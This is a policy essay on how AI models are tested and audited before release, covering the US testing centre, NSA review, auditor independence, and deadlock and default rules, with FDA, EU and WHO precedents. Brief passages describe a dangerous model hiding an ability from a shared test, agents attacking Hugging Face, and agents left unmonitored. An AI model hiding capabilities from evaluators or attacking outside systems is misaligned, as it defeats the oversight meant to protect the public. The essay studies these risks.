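In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of director soon after getting it. Commerce Department officials said in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) that they had decided to move in a different direction and had chosen Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still being onboarded at the time. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article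 in Hindustan Times, says instead that Burns was days into the job when the White House asked him to resign. Some unnamed officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic.

Someone who has recently left Anthropic has a possible conflict of interest when testing its models, so officials may have had a legitimate concern. They could have dealt with it by keeping Burns out of reviews of Anthropic's models and requiring him to give up any financial interest in the company. An auditor would ask whether they considered these steps, and whether they would have treated a former employee of a favoured company the same way.

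Fall resigned in July after three months. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department had not mentioned this in its April statement to Mitchell. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, became acting director, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent director, and no later appointment is known.

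The centre stopped publishing its assessments in June. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told it to stop while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. A White House spokeswoman, asked about this, said only that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd is a Republican who supports the administration's aims on security, so the president's opponents were not the only ones to object.

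Some findings still reached the public. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quotes a July evaluation by the centre and the UK AI Security Institute. The evaluation found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The halt may therefore have been partial, or officials may have relaxed it for a time. AP wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. An auditor would need the original instruction, any exceptions to it, and a list of finished assessments that nobody outside the government had seen.

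Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million, while AP puts it at $10 million. Transformer's figure is higher because it includes half of a $10 million government loan that the centre is spending over two years. Transformer adds that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. By either estimate, the US centre has little money to test most of the world's leading models.

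### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Information cited an unnamed White House official. An unnamed senior Commerce official said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had six months earlier invited the same two men to help manage the centre.

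AP's November account, based on two unnamed former officials, differs slightly. They said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, but they did not describe a completed move. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre, and there is no known public confirmation of the move from the weeks that followed.

Critics told AP they feared that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or that someone could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to detect, because officials may give instructions only in conversation, leaving no written orders for an auditor to read.

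Other people told AP that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information also cited a practical reason, poor coordination with Commerce. The centre seems to have needed more influence. Transformer reported that it had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to withdraw it, but that the tests had little effect on the decision. Neither the government nor the companies have a legal duty to listen to the centre. It may have played a larger part in the GPT-5.6 release, since Axios' source credited its extra tests with allowing the release to go ahead.

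Britain's experience suggests that an institute can be close to the government and still do useful work. The chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Yet according to Transformer, the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on their new models in summer 2026 listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that the American centre had found. The British institute also has far more money and staff than the American centre, so its links to ministers may not explain its success.

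It makes sense for the centre's staff to brief the White House directly, but that closeness is dangerous when the centre has no permanent director and no clear right to publish. Congress could reduce the danger by giving the director a fixed term, requiring a written reason for any removal, and letting the centre publish its findings unless an official signs a specific objection. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill that Transformer describes, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

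Congress has had trouble getting answers. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that Commerce had not produced a single document or formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint concerned the whole department, not the centre specifically. As a member of the minority, she could ask for records but could not compel the department to hand them over. That may change in January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's links to the White House. The chairs could also ask GAO, which has audited the EPA's committees,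 to audit the centre.

### One official who sets the standard and applies it

Executive Order 14409 creates a similar problem at the National Security Agency. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the director chooses a bad threshold, the director is also the person best placed to notice, and outside researchers can't find the mistake because the benchmark is classified.

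Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These non-profit laboratories do long-term work for the government under contracts that restrict their other work. Liu suggests four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't rely on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decision, much as it does under FedRAMP, which has outside assessors check the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

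The proposal would make the assessors independent of the developers but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. The NSA also sponsors another of Liu's candidates, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor that relies on an agency for its next contract may hesitate to tell the agency's director that the threshold is wrong. Congress could choose the assessors instead, or have them send their findings to its intelligence committees as well as to the agency.

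Many regulators both write standards and apply them, as the FDA does for drugs. But companies can challenge the FDA's decisions in court, and outside scientists can read its guidance. The order provides no comparable checks on the NSA, so the case for outside assessors is stronger for the NSA than for the FDA, even if the ones Liu suggests are not fully independent.

### Who appoints and pays AI auditors

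The same questions arise when a private auditor checks a developer. Most proposals try to reduce the developer's control over the auditor, but they start from different points.

| Scheme | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal (January 2026) | The developer, under standard terms | Mainly the developer, until someone finds a better model | A non-profit body that can revoke accreditation |
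| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | The developer, from bodies the attorney general has designated | The developer | The attorney general |
| California's AB 1405 | The audited company, from a state register | The audited company | A state agency that keeps the register and receives complaints |
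| White House Accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's own board |

Brundage and colleagues want accreditation with several tiers, so that an auditor qualified to check a company's security would not automatically be qualified to judge its biological tests. They would let developers correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions, and would send unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. They also suggest that governments make audits a condition of public contracts, which would give developers a commercial reason to accept them. Several of the proposal's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a good reason to ask people outside the field to help write the accreditation rules, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

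The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. An auditor could then be tough on a developer without worrying about losing the next contract. But the fees are optional, so a developer that expected a bad audit could stay out unless a law or a large customer required it to join.

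Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who proposed the clearinghouse, argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so they would leave the audits to private firms. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and a president who can remove the head of the testing centre might also try to influence which auditors the clearinghouse accredits. Congress could give it fixed terms and its own funding, though the same court decisions may limit how well those protections work.

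SB 813 would let California's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm its model caused. That protection would give developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient organisation. A poor certificate could then leave an injured person worse off than no certificate. The attorney general could withdraw an organisation's designation, but would need technical staff to know when to do so.

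The more modest AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol on a public register and give people a way to report misconduct. A register helps customers spot an auditor with a history of complaints, but it leaves the audited company free to choose and pay the auditor. The same concern applies to Illinois's SB 315, another state measure on AI audits. A law that requires developers to undergo an audit does little for independence unless it also limits their control over the auditor. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would have the testing centre license organisations to audit frontier developers, Transformer reported, but would not require developers to follow the auditors' recommendations.

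The White House Accord of 29 September leaves the most to the companies. Besides internal controls and outside audits, it commits its signatories to set up internal teams and an independent committee to oversee them, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) summarises it. On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

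- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because outsiders can see whether a company has announced an auditor. They will learn much less about how good the auditor is. The statement, as CNA reported it, sets no rules on the auditor's access, its right to publish or its other business with the company, so a company could hire a firm that already depends on it for other work.

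The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, according to AP. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the force, which coordinates federal work on AI, has no statutory authority. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role government testing would play if the largest companies also hire their own evaluators. One possible role is checking those evaluators' work, but the testing centre would need more money, a director and permission to publish.

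### Who audits the auditors

If every auditor needs another auditor, the checking never ends. Financial regulation deals with this by putting a public body at the top and making it answer to elected officials. After Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, the largest every year and the rest at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing those companies. A compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI.

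The board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, experienced firms did these audits under detailed, decades-old standards, and AI auditors have no standards as mature.

The inspectors can be compromised too. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired former employees of the board and used confidential information to learn which KPMG audits the board would inspect. Its staff then reworked some of the files. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, and several people involved faced criminal charges. The case strongly supports requiring a cooling-off period before people move between AI auditors and the bodies that inspect them, and keeping the choice of audits secret until the inspectors arrive.

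An AI inspection body could also test auditors by planting known weaknesses in a developer's monitoring system, with the developer's help, and counting how many the auditors find. Suppose it plants ten, and the auditors find six along with 12 real weaknesses. If the real ones are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the auditors have found roughly 60% of them, so there are about 20 and the auditors have missed about eight. The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted weaknesses are easier to find, and it will be rough with only ten planted. But the test measures whether auditors catch problems, which a check of their paperwork can't do.

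## Preventing and resolving deadlock

An advisory body can pass every audit and still leave a release undecided. Its members may disagree, the decision-maker may reject their findings, testing may drag on, or one of several bodies that must all agree may refuse. Different people gain from delay in each case, so a rule that ends one kind of deadlock can make another worse.

### Who gains from delay

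When reviewers disagree, delay helps whoever prefers the status quo. Before a release, that is usually the more cautious reviewers. For a model already on sale, it is the developer, which keeps earning money while the reviewers argue. A decision-maker who has already chosen may also welcome a split, since almost any decision will match some reviewer's advice.

A disagreement between reviewers and the decision-maker becomes a deadlock only if the release needs the reviewers' agreement. Delay gives reviewers with a veto more bargaining power because the developer loses sales every week, so the reviewers may get better safeguards by waiting. They have much less power over a model that the developer's staff already use internally, since the developer gets much of the benefit while the talks continue.

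A review can go unfinished by accident, perhaps because a team is short of staff or a developer sends the wrong checkpoint. But an official may prefer to leave it unfinished, because nobody can blame them for a dangerous release they never approved. A developer that is allowed to release the model once a deadline passes also has a reason to answer the reviewers' questions slowly.

When several bodies must all agree, the last to agree has the most power, because the others have already committed themselves. It can demand something unrelated to the model, such as a bigger role in the next review. The simplest way to prevent this is to let one body decide and have the others advise it. If each body needs a veto, the rules can limit that veto to the body's own subject, so that a cybersecurity agency can't block a model over a biological risk that the health experts have accepted.

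### Five reviewers and the cost of unanimity

Requiring everyone to agree sounds safe, but it blocks many safe models even when each reviewer is good. Suppose five reviewers judge a model independently. Each clears a safe model 90% of the time and wrongly clears a dangerous one 20% of the time. The chance that all five clear a safe model is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If one objection is allowable, there are five more ways to pass, one for each possible objector:

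0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.92

The same sums for a dangerous model use 0.2 and 0.8.

| Votes needed to clear a model | Safe models cleared | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 92% | 0.7% |
| All five | 59% | 0.03% |

Requiring five votes instead of four blocks another 0.64% of dangerous models, but also another 33% of safe ones. In the earlier example, 5% of models were dangerous and releasing one did ten times as much harm as holding back a safe one. With those figures, requiring three votes out of five would give the lowest total loss. Requiring four is better if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 27 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Requiring all five is better only if it does more than about 970 times as much harm, which someone could reasonably believe when the risk is mass casualties.

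These figures hold only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and often they won't be. Reviewers may all use the same public benchmark, test the same checkpoint, rely on the same documents from the developer, or have the same AI model read their transcripts. A dangerous model that can hide an ability in one test can hide it from every reviewer who uses that test.

Suppose 10% of dangerous models beat a test that all five reviewers share, so all five clear them. Each reviewer's overall error rate stays at 20% if each also wrongly clears about 11% of the other dangerous models. All five now clear about 10% of dangerous models, roughly 300 times the earlier figure, and adding more reviewers who use the same test could not bring this below 10%. Shared mistakes also make a unanimity rule less likely to block safe models. If the five always made the same mistakes about safe models, they would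 jointly clear 90% of them.

An organisation should therefore pay for a different test before it pays for another reviewer. It can also have reviewers write down their conclusions before they talk to each other. A decision-maker shouldn't count a joint evaluation by two government institutes as two independent clearances, even if the work is excellent.

### Default rules

A default rule settles what happens if the review is unfinished or the parties can't agree.

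| When time runs out | Who may gain by stalling | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release the model | The developer | A dangerous model gets out because the tests took too long |
| The developer must hold the model back | Opponents of the release, and officials who fear blame | Safe models wait indefinitely for short-staffed reviewers |
| The developer may offer limited access | The developer, if the few customers pay well | The restriction fails, or becomes permanent because nobody finishes the review |
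| A named person or body decides | Whichever side expects that person's support | The tie-breaker is biased or knows too little |

An unfinished review can be evidence in itself. In the earlier example, the decision-maker should hold back a model if its chance of being dangerous is above about 9%. If late reviews had nothing to do with danger, a model with an unfinished review would still have a 5% chance, and release would be the better default. But testers may run late because they have seen something odd. If reviews of dangerous models overran 40% of the time and reviews of safe models 10% of the time, a late review would raise the chance of danger to about 17%:

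(0.05 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.17

With these numbers, holding is the better default if reviews of dangerous models overrun at least 1.9 times as often as reviews of safe ones. Reviewers could check this by recording why each review was late. If the harm is 50 times the benefit instead of ten times, the cutoff falls to about 2%, and holding is better even if a late review is no evidence of danger.

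American drug law once made release the default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA acted to stop it. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. By the time the company withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Later that year, Congress required FDA approval before a new drug could be sold. Under the old default, thalidomide had stayed off the American market only because Kelsey kept restarting the 60-day period despite pressure from the company.

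Limited release, which the government and OpenAI used for GPT-5.6, is an attractive compromise when the developer hosts the model. It is less useful against a model that exceeds its instructions, and it is impossible for open weights because any recipient can share them with everyone else. Holding the release is therefore a much better default for open weights than for a hosted model.

### The American AI Security Act

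The American AI Security Act, a bill before Congress, would allow a veto on a model's release but let the release go ahead if the time for review runs out. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, announced the bill on 18 September 2026 and formally introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Unlike Executive Order 14409, it would make government review compulsory for covered models and extend that review to chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

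According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. It would also provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that the NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government did not finish the review on time, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

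The NSA would therefore have something close to a veto, but only if it finished before the deadline. The deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers, which is a risk because the government has so few testers. It would also let a developer lawfully release a model that the NSA had found alarming on day 59 but had not yet written up. A developer with a weak case would gain by sending its documents late. Congress could prevent this by starting the 30 days only when the NSA confirms it has everything it asked for, and by pausing the count whenever the NSA is waiting for an answer from the developer.

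The NSA could also protect itself by issuing a vague recommendation on day 55, before it loses its power on day 60, and arguing later about whether the developer has followed it. The bill would work better if it required specific recommendations and had someone other than the NSA settle disputes over compliance.

Reviews could also pile up. OpenAI began releasing Astra 56 days after it released GPT-5.6 to the public, so two full-length reviews would have overlapped. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about clearances, but the NSA specialises in electronic intelligence and cybersecurity and would need help from elsewhere to judge a biological test.

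As of 17 November, the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and no later action is known. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though Gottheimer could reintroduce it.

### Safety problems after deadline approvals

The FDA's experience suggests that a deadline can affect decisions even if missing it doesn't trigger automatic approval. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, and the FDA promised faster decisions in return. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the agency was aiming to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

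In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals had bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, counting the safety problems that appeared once patients were using the drugs.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for approvals close to the deadline | 95% confidence interval |
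|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The intervals are very wide because few drugs had these problems, so the study could not show whether the effect was small or enormous.

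The FDA disputed the data. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not replicate the numbers and was sending the journal a detailed letter. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, also said that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group was small and perhaps unusual, since a drug approved very early may be an easy case and one approved late may have had a problem that the company fixed. CTV News reported that Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, told reporters the agency would not approve a drug that was not ready.

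In July 2008 Carpenter acknowledged mistakes that the FDA had found, but said the agency's own records also contained errors. He kept his conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the revised figures, the 88 drugs approved near deadlines had a 15% chance of a later severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so changing a few approval dates could change the result considerably.

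In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues used more data and again found more safety problems with drugs approved just before the deadline. They suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation. The link is plausible, and a second analysis supports it, but nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random. The studies also don't show that deadlines did more harm than good, because patients benefit from getting an effective drug sooner.

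Under Gottheimer's bill, a model could be released if the NSA missed its deadline, whereas the FDA could miss its deadline without a drug going on the market. The NSA's reviewers would therefore be under more pressure to finish, though they might respond with hasty objections instead of hasty approvals. An interim report halfway through the review would help, because the developer could start fixing problems and the NSA could see early whether it needed the extra 30 days.

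### Glyphosate and mpox

In 2023 the European Union had to decide whether to renew its approval of glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had called it probably carcinogenic in 2015, but EU agencies disagreed. In July 2023 the European Food Safety Authority reported no "critical" concern, meaning one affecting every proposed use. It also listed gaps in the data and found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 uses it examined.

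The European Commission proposed renewing the approval of glyphosate for ten years. Approving or rejecting the proposal required a qualified majority, at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Member states voted in October and again in November, and neither side reached the threshold. Germany, France and Italy, the three most populous countries, were among those that abstained in November. The existing approval would expire on 15 December, and EU rules left the decision to the Commission if the governments could not agree. The Commission renewed the approval for ten years, with conditions that included a ban on using glyphosate to dry crops before harvest.

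Farmers and manufacturers got a timely answer that followed the EU's own scientific assessment. But governments could abstain, tell voters that Brussels had decided, and let the Commission take the blame. The Commission was also breaking a tie over its own proposal, which it could adopt unless a qualified majority opposed it. For AI, the body that proposed a release should not be the one that breaks a tie over it.

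The EU's approval of glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the scientific assessment was not ready, so the Commission extended the approval by a year. In February 2025, ruling on this and other extensions, the EU's General Court held that such extensions could not be automatic and that the Commission had to consider whether the applicant had contributed to the delay. The same principle would suit AI, where a developer that caused a delay should not benefit from the missed deadline.

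The World Health Organization (WHO) resolved a different kind of disagreement in 2022. On 21 July its emergency committee met to advise on mpox, a viral disease that was spreading in many countries where it had been rare. Nine members opposed declaring an international emergency and six supported it. Opponents pointed out that most patients had mild illness and that most cases were still among men who had sex with men, and they worried about stigma. Supporters expected further waves and wanted to act while the outbreak might still be stopped.

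Two days later the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency. By then WHO had received reports of more than 16,000 cases and five deaths. No director-general had declared an emergency without the committee's backing before. The rules allowed it, because the committee only advises and the director-general must also weigh other factors.

WHO got a quick and clear decision, and published both sides' arguments, so outsiders could see that the Director-General had gone against the majority and why. WHO lost some of the authority a committee's endorsement brings, and future members may wonder how much their votes matter. Reported cases began falling in August, but vaccination and changes in behaviour were already under way, so the fall doesn't prove he was right.

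Tedros also chose the option that was easier to reverse. The committee had to reconsider the emergency within three months, and WHO ended it in May 2023. A person who breaks a tie over an AI model can do the same by delaying its release for a few weeks or releasing it to a small group, rather than publishing the weights, which can't be undone.

### Escalation with time limits

A tie-breaker should not have to settle every disagreement. Charnock and colleagues propose escalating disagreements in steps. Evaluators would first take their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases go to a government body.

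Evaluators and company staff should settle many disputes without involving the board. When METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. But a senior employee may be tempted to play down a problem that is more expensive to fix, or may lack the authority to stop a launch, so evaluators also need a way to raise disputes with the board.

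For the government step, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' contract should specify the agency, what is serious enough to report (such as possible crimes and imminent threats to safety), and what the company may still redact. They accept that companies may be reluctant to host evaluators who can go to the government, and that this step will be hard to establish while the assessments are voluntary. They also want individual evaluators to have whistleblower protection in case the agreed route fails.

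The proposal does not set time limits, specify restrictions during a dispute, or settle which findings should trigger each step. Without a time limit, a company can leave a complaint with the senior employee until after the launch. A workable version for a disputed release might look like this:

| Who has the dispute | Time to answer | Restriction in the meantime | When it moves up |
|---|---|---|---|
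| Senior safety employee | 2 working days | The model stays at its current stage of release | No answer, or the evaluators reject the answer in writing |
| Board or safety committee | 7 days | The same, and staff switch off the disputed function | The board overrules the evaluators on a risk of severe harm, or does not answer |
| Government body with legal powers | 30 days | Vetted users only; no release of weights | The agency decides and gives reasons, or a court hears an appeal |

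The whole process would take less than six weeks. Organisations could set different time limits, but they should set them before a dispute begins. If one level does not respond in time, the dispute has to move up to the next. Otherwise, any level could block it by doing nothing.

If the dispute concerns internal use, holding back the public release does not help, so the interim restriction should apply to the agents, for example by removing their internet access or their permission to change code. Evaluators also need to be able to skip a level of escalation in an emergency. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a few days in July, and a board with a week to reply might have answered after the attack had ended.

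The government step depends on having an agency with the power to act. The European Commission can restrict a model, but the US testing centre can only give its opinion. For an American evaluator to get more than advice from the government, Congress would have to give the centre or another agency the power to order a temporary hold.

### The objection that a way out weakens the veto

A veto has force because the developer can proceed only by satisfying the person who holds it. If the developer can appeal to a board or wait 60 days, it has less reason to fix the problem. Every extra level of appeal also gives the people below it an excuse not to decide. A senior employee can tell the evaluators that the board will decide, and the board can wait for the government.

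Sahoo and colleagues describe this as "organized irresponsibility", in which everyone can deny being in control while the harm goes ahead. In their toy model, enforceability in a chain of *n* actors is 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ *n*, so it falls from 100% with one actor to about 30% with three. But most of that fall comes from dividing by *n*, which assumes that the actors share one fixed amount of responsibility. That assumption fits badly with a ladder with deadlines, because each level has the whole responsibility for a few days and has to sign its answer.

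The objection is much stronger against a deadline than against an appeal. In the earlier example, reviewers flagged 135 models, of which 40 were dangerous and 95 were safe. If every flag lapsed after 60 days, developers would release all 135, which would save 95 units of loss on the safe models and add 400 on the dangerous ones. If an appeal body instead approved half of the safe models and 5% of the dangerous ones, it would save 47.5 units and add 20. To break even, the body must approve safe models at about 4.2 times the rate of dangerous ones.

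Some appeal bodies would not judge a dispute fairly, particularly a board that hears only from the executives who want the launch. The reviewers should be able to see the appeal and answer it, and the developer should have to bring new evidence or identify a specific mistake in the review. A body that approves nearly every appeal is no better than a deadline after which the developer can release anyway.

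If a veto cannot be appealed, people who want to overturn a decision may put pressure on the reviewers instead. Two successive US administrations dismissed the EPA's scientific advisers, who had no veto. Reviewers who could block a product worth billions, with nobody able to correct their mistakes, would face more pressure than those advisers did. They might lose their jobs, or avoid trouble by using the veto less often than they should.
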